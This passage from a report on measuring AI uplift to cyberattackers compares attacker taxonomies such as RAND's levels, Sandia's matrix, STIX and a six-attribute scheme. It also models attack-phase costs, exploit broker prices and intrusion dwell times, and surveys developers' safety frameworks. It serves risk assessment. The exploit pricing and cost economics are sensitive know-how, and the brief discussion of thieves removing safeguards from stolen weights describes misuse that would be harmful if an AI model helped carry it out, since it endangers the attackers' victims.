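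The scores carry over badly to measurements of uplift, mainly because they describe the most capable actor in each level. A developer planning its defences should overestimate attackers rather than underestimate them, but overestimating what attackers can do without AI makes uplift look smaller. Suppose the best syndicates have a 70% chance of exploiting a zero-day without AI and typical ones have 30%. A model that brings the typical syndicates up to 70% has greatly increased the number of dangerous groups, but OC3's score stays at 4. An assessor needs a baseline for the typical member of a level, and preferably for a weak one as well.

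Including willingness in the scores also makes it impossible to distinguish throughput uplift from capability uplift. A model might make an attack so cheap or safe that an attacker who already had the skill now chooses to carry it out. The score would rise just as it would if the model had given the attacker a new skill.

The table also covers only one kind of harm, the theft of model weights. RAND chose vectors that help someone reach and steal weights, and did not score the ability to combine them into a full operation. A ransomware group also has to lock the victim's files and collect a payment, and someone attacking a power grid has to know how the equipment works. An assessor concerned with these attacks can keep the level definitions but needs a new list of steps and new scores.

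The attacker a developer most needs to keep out may also differ from the one who would gain most from the model. An OC5 operation might steal the weights of a well-protected model and gain very little hacking ability from them. If the thieves then leaked the weights, amateurs could get the model without its safeguards. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training method is of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

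Theft connects the two uses of the levels. If a company's security would stop OC2 but not OC3, an OC3 group could steal the weights and remove the safeguards, so an assessor should measure uplift to that group with the safeguards off. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because groups at every level from OC1 to OC5 can download the weights. Zhang points out that the developers of these models cannot take them back or monitor how people use them.

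A single scale also fits attackers with unbalanced resources poorly. RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, but one of them might have $1 million and nobody who can write an exploit. Defenders can reasonably assume that such a group could hire the people it lacks. In an assessment of uplift, however, the missing skill may be the most important fact about the group, because a model could supply it for far less than a team of professionals would charge.

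## Describing an attacker by several attributes

A single scale describes an attacker well only if skill, money, people and patience rise together. They often do, because an organisation with money can hire skilled people and wait for results, but an attacker's skill and resources can also differ widely. STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, therefore has one field for skill and another for resources. Its entry on *Threat Actor Sophistication* explains that a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill might have those of an organised crime ring.

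Assigning a rich but unskilled group to the higher level suits a defender, but it hides the uplift the group would get from a model that supplies the missing skill. Assigning the group to the lower level is no safer for an assessor, because that ignores the money the group could spend on running the model.

### Earlier schemes with separate attributes

Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US Department of Energy, developed one of the first such schemes. *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005) proposed six levels of threat to computer systems. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) extended the scheme to physical attacks and increased the number of levels to eight, with Level 1 the most capable. The researchers wanted intelligence agencies to be able to tell power companies how capable an attacker was without revealing classified details.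 An agency could tell a company that an attacker was Level 3, and the company could look up what that meant.

The "generic threat matrix" has three attributes for commitment (time, intensity and stealth) and four for resources, including access. Intensity is how much the attacker will risk, and access is the ability to place someone inside a restricted system.

| Level | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access | Technical staff | Time | Intensity | Stealth |
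|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | High | Hundreds of people | Many years | High | High |
| 2 | Medium | High | Medium | Several small teams | Many years | High | High |
| 3 | High | Medium | Medium | Several small teams | Up to several years | High | High |
| 4 | High | Medium | Medium | One small team | Up to several months | Medium | High |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | Medium | One small team | Up to several months | High | Medium |
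| 6 | Medium | Medium | Low | One or a few people | Up to several months | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | Low | Low | Low | One small team | Up to several years | Medium | Medium |
| 8 | Low | Low | Low | One or a few people | Up to a few weeks | Low | Low |

The seven scales allow 3,888 combinations, but the matrix contains only eight. An analyst chooses the row that fits best, so a single number still describes the attacker. Duggan and colleagues meant the attributes to be independent, yet they also wrote that attackers with more technical staff "will necessarily have greater" intensity, knowledge and access. In their own table, however, Level 7 has more staff than Level 6 but less knowledge. The ranking also depends on the kind of attack. Level 2 outranks Level 3 overall but has less cyber knowledge, so an assessor who cares only about hacking might reverse them.

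Duggan and colleagues relied on professional judgement, informed by reports of past attacks. They left funding out of the matrix because the value of money changes and is hard to translate into capability. They called it a multiplier that can strengthen some attributes but may weaken stealth, since a group that buys help from outsiders is easier to detect. This was reasonable in 2007, but money now also buys computing for AI models. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks with a larger budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. An assessor using Sandia's matrix would therefore have to add a budget.

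*Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30), from the US standards agency NIST, rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting on three separate five-level scales. MITRE's Cyber Prep method uses the same three properties. The capability scale would not help describe the rich, unskilled group, because it combines expertise, resources and opportunity in one rating. It is also coarse, since "moderate" covers 21 to 79 points out of 100.

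The other two scales contain information that the tiers lack. Attackers on the two lowest steps of the intent scale don't care whether they are detected, so a model that hides intrusions is of little use to them, but attackers on the second-highest step care a great deal. The targeting scale runs from attackers with no particular victim in mind to those who persistently pursue one organisation, its staff and its suppliers. A model that lowers the marginal cost of each attack would be more useful to the first kind.

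Version 2.1 of STIX, maintained by the standards body OASIS Open (2025), has a skill scale with seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. A "strategic" attacker can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities, much like the Defense Science Board's Tier V. That takes access to suppliers as well as skill, so even this scale does not fully separate skill from resources. An older version, STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, describes innovators as the attackers who discover most zero-days. AI weakens this criterion, and the boundary between Tiers II and III, by making zero-days easier to discover. Zhang also points out that analysts use the STIX terms as labels for sharing intelligence, and that the terms were not designed for calibrating tests.

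IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, keeps the attributes together. It has four security levels, each defined by what a system should withstand:

- Level 1 is for casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 is for deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 is for sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation.
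- Level 4 has the same means and skills as Level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation.

An attacker with extensive resources and only generic skills fits none of these definitions. This is less of a problem for a defensive standard, because the designer can prepare for the stronger attacker. The standard does let the designer set a different level for each of seven groups of security requirements. Engineers abbreviate the levels as SL1 to SL4, but these are unrelated to RAND's security levels.

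### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang designed a taxonomy specifically for evaluations of AI models, after finding that developers' safety policies described attackers unevenly or not at all. The taxonomy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. The assessor chooses a tier or range of tiers for each of six attributes and writes the result as a vector.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
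|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts AI models through existing interfaces | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and automated workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Achieves new breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Has some specific expertise and can plan | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
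| Organisational capacity (C) | 1–4 people who share all the work | 4–12, informal leadership | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted, through an institution or other intermediary | Purpose-built and under its own control | Large, permanent facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
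| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 day to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

The first attribute, "technical sophistication", means skill with AI models, while hacking skill counts as prior domain knowledge. An experienced hacker whose only AI experience is using a chatbot might be S1 and P5, and a machine-learning engineer who knows nothing about security might be S4 and P1. The other schemes don't make this distinction. It is probably the taxonomy's most useful feature for measuring uplift, because an attacker's hacking skill affects how much help they need from a model and their AI skill affects how much they can get.

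Infrastructure is also separate from finance, because infrastructure covers what the attacker already controls and finance covers what the attacker could still buy. A student with access to a university's computers might have good infrastructure but no money.

Zhang built the taxonomy using a method from information-systems research, which is to decide what the categories are for, propose some, and revise them until they meet a list of conditions. The six attributes came mainly from RAND's operational capacity levels, Lockheed Martin's kill chain and two studies of biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Zhang then divided each attribute into tiers using different literature. The AI-skill tiers adapt the STIX vocabulary. The knowledge tiers draw on models of how people acquire skills and on research into the hands-on experience that weapons programmes need. The organisational tiers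 come largely from a study of 254 cases in a terrorism database, and each adds one feature, such as a leader or defined roles. Zhang based the infrastructure tiers on a distinction from intrusion analysis between equipment attackers own and equipment they use through an intermediary.

The money tiers are based largely on the costs of terrorist attacks. Zhang's main source is a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Individual cases provide other points on the scale, including the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 (at most $75), the attacks of September 11, 2001 (about $900,000) and the nerve-gas programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million). Zhang checked the boundaries against current prices for AI computing, malware and laboratory equipment, and calls the top tier preliminary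 because there is little data for it.

The main cyber example in the $1–10 million tier is the ransomware group Conti, which spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. That figure covers a year of running an organisation, whereas the September 11 figure covers one operation. An assessor who puts a ransomware group in this tier should therefore state whether the budget is for one attack or a year of attacks.

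Zhang used two sources for time. One is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those took less than a day to plan, a quarter took up to 20 days and half took up to 95. The other is data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

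Zhang acknowledges that the first source measures preparation and the second measures the intrusion itself, and treats both as rough guides. Detection times depend on the defender as well as the attacker's patience, so a group that planned for a year and was caught on its third day inside counts as a three-day intrusion. Zhang also made the two shortest tiers narrow in case AI shortens attacks, so those tiers partly reflect a forecast.

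The taxonomy comes from a master's capstone, and only Zhang judged whether it met its conditions. Zhang did not have several assessors classify the same attackers independently, so it is unknown how often they would agree.

### One criminal group on several scales

Zhang's cyber example is a group of five criminals who want quick profits. They have an informal leader, commercially available exploit tools and moderate funds, but limited knowledge of their targets. Their vector is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The table below places each attribute on the two main scales.

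| Attribute | The group | Defense Science Board | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill | Builds automated workflows (S3) | No criterion | No criterion |
| Hacking knowledge | Knows concepts, follows instructions (P2) | Tier I | OC1 |
| People | Five, informal leader (C2) | Below Tier IV | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Infrastructure | Its own (I3) | No criterion | OC2 or OC3 |
| Money | $50,000–$1 million (F3) | Tier III, if funding counts | OC3 |
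| Time | 1 day to 1 week (T2) | No criterion | OC1 |

The Defense Science Board's scale puts this group in Tier I because it runs other people's exploits. The tier does not reflect the group's money, equipment or skill with AI. The group could also afford to buy a zero-day. It would then be using a weapon associated with Tier III but would remain in Tier I, because the definitions do not mention buyers.

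RAND's levels include more of the group's attributes, but these attributes match different levels. The group's budget is 5 to 100 times OC2's limit of $10,000, which puts it in OC3. Its labour is at most five weeks in total, which is close to OC2's one professional working for several weeks and far below the roughly three years of work from OC3's ten professionals. But the OC2 professional knows far more about hacking than the group's five members do. OC2 is probably the best compromise, although it overstates the group's skill and greatly understates its budget.

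The group would probably fall at Level 8 of Sandia's matrix, alongside the weakest attackers, because it has a few people, little knowledge and only days available. Its money would not affect the placement, which is uncertain because Zhang's vector does not include intensity or stealth. If both were medium, Level 7 would fit equally well.

These forced placements could distort an uplift test. An assessor who called the group OC3 might recruit experienced professionals, who would need little of the knowledge a model can provide. One who called it Tier I might recruit beginners and give them a chatbot and a small allowance, without automated workflows or a serious computing budget. Both tests would probably understate the uplift, because this group has a gap that a model could fill, and the money and AI skill to use the model well. Zhang would design the test around that gap.

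### What more attributes cost

Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles, and no laboratory could test more than a handful. Many profiles must be rare or implausible, such as an institution with more than a hundred members, $10 million and less than a day to act, but the taxonomy has no data on which ones are common. Even if all 272 dated terrorism cases had complete profiles, there would be only one case for about every 46 combinations.

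The data also describe one attribute at a time. The money and time figures come from different attackers, so they cannot show how often a well-funded group is also in a hurry. An assessor would need to know this to decide whether a mixed profile is realistic.

More attributes also create more opportunities for error. Zhang describes the five criminals as having "intermediate" technical fluency and rented infrastructure, but assigns them a vector with S3 and I3. In the taxonomy, "intermediate" is S2, and I3 requires infrastructure that the attacker owns and controls. If the taxonomy's creator can describe an attacker one way and code it another, two laboratories could easily assign different vectors to the same group.

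In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) compare Sandia's eight-level matrix with MITRE's method. They admit that the eight levels leave out attackers who are strong in some respects and weak in others, but argue that finding the closest of a few levels is much easier than searching a large space of possibilities, and is probably adequate in most cases. They work at Sandia, so they were defending their own institution's scheme, and they give no count of how many real attackers fit a level closely. Still, a short list makes it more likely that two assessors will test the same kind of attacker and can compare their results.

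### When to use a level and when to use a profile

An assessor can combine the two approaches by first placing each attribute on RAND's scale separately. If all the placements are within one level of each other, a single level is enough. A lone professional with four weeks and $20,000 has slightly more than OC2's budget, but rating that person OC2 would hardly change a test. A single level is also enough for planning defences, where it is safe to round up.

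The assessor needs a profile if the placements are two or more levels apart and the attribute that differs from the others could affect the test or the uplift. Hacking skill, labour and money for computing nearly always can, but the ability to break into a building would not affect a test run entirely on a simulated network. RAND's scale does not include skill with AI, so the assessor should always state it separately.

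The assessor can give the nearest level and list the exceptions instead of writing out a full vector. Zhang's group would be OC2 with an OC3 budget, OC1 hacking skill, at most a week to work, and the ability to build automated tools around an AI model.

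## Attaching phase costs to a tier

A level or a list of attributes describes what an attacker has. To estimate uplift, an assessor also needs to know what each phase of an attack costs that attacker. There seems to be no public data set of phase costs by tier. The assessor has to piece them together from evidence that nobody collected with tiers in mind: a cost study by Google DeepMind, the prices that brokers offer for exploits, and records of how long intruders stay in a network.

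### Google DeepMind's cost study

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of phases that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. They propose to track these costs as economists track inflation, with a "basket" of seven kinds of typical attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. But a basket that averages the costs of novices and intelligence services can misrepresent both, just as a consumer price index based on an average household can mislead a pensioner who spends half her income on heating.

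To choose the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They describe the data as the use of Gemini by known "advanced persistent threats" from more than 20 countries. These are organised groups, usually state-backed, that pursue a target over a long period. The attempts cover every phase of an attack, from reading about published flaws to picking out sensitive documents in large data stores.

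These records show where attackers look for help, but not what a phase costs or how useful the help was. An attacker might ask a chatbot for help with dozens of small tasks, saving ten minutes on each, and never ask about the one that takes a year. The records start from identified groups, which is rare in this field, but the study gives no figures for individual groups and leaves out attackers who use other companies' models.

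The researchers based their first list of bottlenecks on reconstructions of real breaches by the security company Mandiant, which include a timeline of each attack. The list includes finding the flaw, building a reliable exploit and keeping the flaw secret for zero-day attacks, and gathering information about the target for phishing. These are qualitative judgements, and the cost figures come from the survey of ten Google experts.

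The survey's thirteen attacks, all from 2010 or later, included Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert assessed two attacks, which gave seven attacks two estimates and six attacks one. The experts received a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved in each phase, then estimated the days of work and the direct expenses, such as hardware, that the phase would require. When an attack had only one estimate, a second expert commented on it. Experts who shared an attack could revise their figures after seeing each other's. The researchers valued labour at $500,000 a year.

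| Phase | Average share of resources | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |

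The average percentages appear to cover all thirteen attacks, although one sentence in the study suggests that each average covers only the attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. The narrower reading can't be right for the percentages, because a bottleneck takes at least 10% of an attack's resources by definition, and four of the seven averages are below 10%. The seven also add up to about 100%. If they do cover all thirteen attacks, installation's 3% combines two attacks in which it took at least 10% with eleven in which it took less.

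SolarWinds inflates the averages in the third row. Without it, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, the experts must have estimated about $6.6 million for this phase of SolarWinds, or 97% of that attack's resources. The intruders had a way into thousands of organisations through one software supplier, and the work of going through so many victims may explain the cost. An assessor worried about a campaign like SolarWinds should give work after entry far more weight than the averages imply.

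The estimates can't be used to identify a tier, because the experts all imagined the same median-skilled Google specialist. Differences in pay alone can change each phase's share of the total cost. Suppose one phase takes $90,000 of labour at Google's rate and another takes $10,000 of rented servers, so labour is 90% of the total. For a group that pays a tenth as much, the labour costs $9,000 and the servers become the larger expense. The experts also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need for each phase. Those estimates would be closer to a figure for the top tiers, but the study does not publish their averages.

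The seven average costs total about $840,000, which is within RAND's $1 million budget for an OC3 operation, even though governments have blamed states for several of the thirteen attacks. This doesn't mean a criminal syndicate could have carried out Stuxnet, because the experts were pricing a copy of an attack whose method they already knew. The original attackers also had to pay for ideas that failed, and some of them could draw on a state's intelligence and access.

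### Exploit prices and development times

Market prices are more direct evidence about the cost of tools, since they don't depend on an imagined specialist. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects price lists that were public in early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered these amounts for exploits:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5–7 million |
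| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, with no action by the victim | $1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| Common home routers | $50,000 |

The most expensive exploit costs 140 times as much as the cheapest, so an assessor needs to name the product before pricing "a zero-day". An OC2 professional with $10,000 could not buy any exploit on the list. An OC3 syndicate could buy an exploit for network equipment and have 90% of its budget left. An OC4 operation could afford an iPhone exploit, but only by spending at least half its $10 million. TrendAI considers exploits for network equipment cheap for the access they provide, and thinks this is why state-sponsored groups favour them.

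These figures are offers, and sale prices may differ. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence and counts a broker's public list only as an offer. It ranks press reports with named sources higher, such as the report that the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 in the San Bernardino iPhone case. The Russian broker Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million. According to SecurityWeek, its chief executive claimed that rivals were probably paying more than their public lists showed, though he was defending an unusually high offer of his own.

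The lists also show what brokers pay researchers, so customers presumably pay more. A syndicate with enough money might still find no broker willing to sell, because brokers say they usually resell to government agencies and contractors, according to 9to5Mac. The syndicate could also try criminal forums. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* records a $30,000 asking price for an exploit against Fortinet's operating system, less than a third of Crowdfense's offer, though the two exploits may not be equivalent.

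A price therefore shows roughly who could afford an exploit, but not who used it. An attacker seen with a $100,000 exploit may have bought it, written it, stolen it or worked it out from a patch.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four things that people often price as one: a defect, a building block for exploiting it, a chain of exploits that work together, and access to a victim. This helps an assessor avoid counting costs twice. Someone who sells access to a company's network has already completed delivery, exploitation and probably installation. Adding the usual cost of those phases to the price of that access would count the same work again.

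Development times are harder to find. Rodriguez and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that finding a zero-day can take months of expert work. In a case TrendAI describes, the software company Ivanti patched a flaw on 11 February 2025, and a group that analysts call UNC5221 began exploiting it in mid-March. If the group worked from the patch, it needed about a month at most. It might have finished in a week and waited, and the dates aren't enough to tell how many people did the work.

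Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports an average "time to exploit" of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws before a patch was available. The count starts from the patch, not from the day the attacker began work, so it doesn't measure development time. The average can fall because attackers write exploits faster or because they use more zero-days.

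The use of a zero-day also does not show that an attacker is a state. The three flaws that attackers exploited most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, and Mandiant attributes the exploitation of one, in Oracle's business software, to a group it suspects is the criminal gang FIN11. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the security firm VulnCheck found more than half of the flaws linked to ransomware began as zero-days.

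### Time inside the network

The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14 days in 2025, but dwell times varied widely. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, averaged 393 days.

A long stay in a network doesn't by itself show that an attacker is top-tier. Mandiant found the same median stay, 122 days, for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Employers give these workers access on their first day, so they don't need an exploit or a way past the firewall. A spy hiding in a router needs quite different skills to go unnoticed for that long.

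Short stays can be deliberate. A ransomware crew has to reveal itself to collect a payment, and Mandiant found that the attackers themselves told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Defenders also affect how long attackers stay. TechTarget notes that the median stay fell from 416 days about fifteen years ago to 11 days in 2024, and credits both better monitoring and attacks that victims notice quickly. An attacker who could once have stayed for a year might now last two weeks while being just as capable.

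Converting these times into costs is mostly guesswork. At Google DeepMind's rate of $500,000 a year, one person working full-time for 122 days would cost about $167,000. But an intruder may leave a program dormant for weeks, or have ten people reading the stolen files. TechTarget cites the security firm ReliaQuest's finding that attackers took an average of 34 minutes to move to other machines in 2025. At the same rate, one person's labour for that time would cost about $140, excluding the training, tools and failed intrusions that made such speed possible.

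Some intrusions also involve more than one group. Help Net Security reports that in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another, up from 4% in 2022. The median time before the hand-over fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial break-in. The second group does no work to gain entry, although it may pay its partner. RAND's levels rank operations, so an assessor using them should count the resources of both groups.

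Mandiant sorts attackers by motive rather than by tier. Of the groups it observed in 2025, 41% sought money and 16% engaged in espionage. Analysts often know too little about a group to estimate its budget. Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) states that 205 of the 288 groups Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations were newly tracked.

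Even access to an attacker's own computer may not be enough to determine the attacker's tier. In August 2025, the hacking magazine *Phrack* published an analysis of an attacker's compromised workstation and attributed it to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. TrendAI and two other companies concluded that the owner was more likely aligned with China and imitating North Korean methods. A state connection would suggest a high tier, but TrendAI inferred from the mixture of free and custom tools that the owner had limited resources.

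An assessor must therefore use judgement to assign these figures to a tier, and should give ranges. The assessor can compare price lists with a tier's budget. Dwell times for espionage are a reasonable starting point for a patient state team, if the assessor excludes cases involving fraudulent employees. Google DeepMind's figures for each phase's share of the cost fit an attacker with skilled, highly paid staff and a known plan, and are less reliable for attackers who differ more from that description.

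### The cost of one operation

With estimates for each phase, an assessor can calculate what one operation costs:

**cost per operation = sum over phases of (fixed cost ÷ number of operations + marginal cost)**

The number of operations that share a cost can differ between phases. An exploit might be used in twenty operations, and a set of rented servers in three. Marginal costs include the labour for each new victim and any fee for using an AI model.

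RAND warns against the common shortcut of judging an attack by its end-to-end cost. For example, an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but if a state uses it in 50 operations, the cost is only $10,000 per operation. TrendAI mentions campaigns that used one exploit for network equipment against hundreds of victims. If such an exploit cost $100,000 and was used against 200 victims, the cost would be $500 per victim, which is less than RAND's budget for an amateur.

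End-to-end cost therefore overstates what an established state spends on its next attack. It also overstates how much the state would save if AI made tools cheaper, because the state was already spreading their cost over many attacks.

Reuse has limits, since each attack may reveal the exploit to defenders. If the chance of losing it is 5% each time, the exploit will last for 20 operations on average. Dividing its cost by 20 gives the expected replacement cost per operation. AI can make an exploit cheaper, but it can also shorten the exploit's life, because defenders can use a model to find the same flaw.

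The formula gives the cost of an attempt, and attempts often fail. If each costs $10,000 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50,000 on average. A model that raises the success rate to two in five halves this to $25,000 at the same price per attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore include both success rate and completion time among their measures of cost reduction.

### A small actor and a state team

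In an invented example, a small actor spends $10,000 on an operation, including $4,000 on tools. A state team spends $900,000 on each operation, including $50,000 on adapting its tools. The state has also spent $2 million developing those tools, which it uses in 20 operations. An AI model then cuts the cost of all tool work by 80% for both attackers. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

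| Phase | Small actor | State, fixed cost shared over 20 operations | State, fixed cost charged to one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Tools | 4 | 150 | 2,050 |
| Access | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Movement inside the network | 2 | 300 | 300 |
| Objective | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Total before AI | 10 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Total with AI | 6.8 | 880 | 1,260 |
| Saving | 32% | 12% | 57% |

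The small actor's tool cost falls from 4 to 0.8, which saves 32% of the operation's total cost. If the fixed cost is shared across operations, the state's tool cost falls from 150 to 30, which saves 12%. If the assessor instead charges the whole $2 million to one operation, the state's tool cost falls from 2,050 to 410 and the saving appears to be 57%. This change in accounting alone makes the state, rather than the small actor, appear to gain more in proportion to its costs.

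For an established state, 12% is the better estimate of the saving from AI. Its full programme of 20 operations costs $20 million without AI and $17.6 million with it. If the state already has the tools and is deciding whether to attack one more target, it has already spent the $2 million. AI can then cut only the adaptation cost, from $50,000 to $10,000, a saving of about 4% of the $900,000 that the extra attack would cost.

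The 57% does apply to a new entrant that has no tools and wants to attack only one target, because it would have to pay the full development cost for that one attack. An assessor worried about more states acquiring this ability should use the end-to-end figure, but RAND's warning concerns states that acquired it long ago.

Defenders' use of AI changes the result only slightly here. If AI halves the time defenders take to find the flaws the state exploits, the state's tools last for 10 operations instead of 20. An operation with AI then costs $900,000, and the saving falls from 12% to 10%.

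Percentages also don't show the amounts saved, which are $120,000 per operation for the state and $3,200 per operation for the small actor. Whether a saving leads to more attacks depends on whether money was limiting the attacker.

### The ceiling on savings from one phase

Suppose a phase takes a share *s* of an operation's cost, and AI makes that phase *k* times cheaper. The other phases still cost 1 − *s* of the original total, and the improved phase now costs *s*/*k*, so the attacker can run 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as many operations on the same budget. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* approaches zero and the multiplier approaches **1/(1 − *s*)**, a ceiling that no improvement in that phase alone can exceed. Amdahl's law in computing describes the same limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

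The small actor spends 40% of its budget on tools, so even free tools would let it run at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, times as many operations. The fivefold saving already lets it run 1.47 times as many. The established state spends 15% on tools, so its limit is 1.18 times as many. Charging the fixed cost to a single operation raises the tool share to 71% and the apparent limit to 3.4 times as many.

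Google DeepMind's averages give a ceiling of 1.56 for weaponization and 1.03 for installation. A model that made both weaponization and reconnaissance free would remove 55% of the cost and allow 2.2 times as many operations. Averages can mislead here too. Actions on objectives average 17.6% of the cost, which implies a ceiling of 1.2, but if the phase really took 97% of the resources in the SolarWinds campaign, the ceiling for a similar campaign would be about 30.

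An improvement in one phase also changes which phase matters next. After the fivefold saving, tools account for 12% of the small actor's costs, while access and movement account for 29% each. An assessor who keeps testing models on tool-building because it was once the largest expense will no longer be measuring the phase where further savings matter most.

The ceiling holds only if money limits the number of attacks and the other phases cost the same as before. It offers little reassurance about a model that can carry out every phase, because such a model changes the cost of all of them. The remaining limits are then the cost of computing, the supply of worthwhile targets and how often the attacks succeed.

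### When a lower price makes an attack possible

In the examples so far, both attackers could afford their operations before AI arrived. Suppose now that the small actor's target patches its systems, so the old tools stop working and the actor needs a new exploit. The actor's other phases still cost $6,000, and its budget is still $10,000.

If the exploit costs $8,000, the operation costs $14,000 and the actor can't carry it out. If AI lowers the price of the exploit to $3,000, the operation costs $9,000 and becomes possible. The total falls by 36%, close to the 32% saving that gave the actor throughput uplift in the earlier example, but this saving gives it capability uplift.

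The actor has $4,000 left for the exploit after paying for the other phases. A model that lowers the exploit's cost from $8,000 to $5,000 saves 37.5% on that phase but leaves the operation $1,000 over budget. The attack becomes affordable once the exploit costs $4,000, and any further saving only leaves the actor with more money. The assessor can calculate this threshold before testing the model by subtracting the cost of the other phases from the chosen tier's budget.

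Better exploit development would let the small actor attack a target it could not reach before, but spending data cannot show this kind of uplift. Before AI, the actor spent nothing on new exploits because it never tried to develop one. Exploit development's share of its spending is therefore zero, and the calculated ceiling on uplift from improving that phase is 1/(1 − 0), or 1, which means no gain.

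The same gap affects evidence from investigations. Zhang points out that the kill chain and ATT&CK are organised around behaviour that analysts have already observed. Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that happened, so its evidence leaves out attacks that amateurs gave up on after seeing the price of an exploit.

A zero in an attacker's accounts can also mean that a partner did the work or that the attack didn't need that phase. To find out which explanation applies, an assessor has to ask people who know such groups or watch testers of similar skill attempt the phase without AI. If the attacker can't complete the phase and nobody will sell the result, a model that completes it at a price the attacker can afford provides capability uplift. The value of that uplift can't be expressed as a percentage saving, because there was no earlier price to reduce.

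## Which attackers developers' safety frameworks name

An AI developer may have already chosen an attacker for its assessors in its safety framework, the published policy that sets its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had such a policy on 21 April 2026 and copied every phrase describing an attacker into a table, with one column for cyberattacks and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

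In the cyber column, only three of the twelve developers describe attackers whose abilities the model could raise: Amazon, Microsoft and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers. The column is blank for Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions "a determined actor" but gives no skill level or budget. Meta's entry is about how long a task would take experts, and Google DeepMind's is about people who might steal the model. OpenAI's entry uses the phrases "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers", but neither appears in its threshold definitions.

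Even where companies do describe people, their labels are hard to compare. In their passages on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives the same kind of education as an example of medium skill. The same graduate would therefore represent a different skill level in each company's tests.

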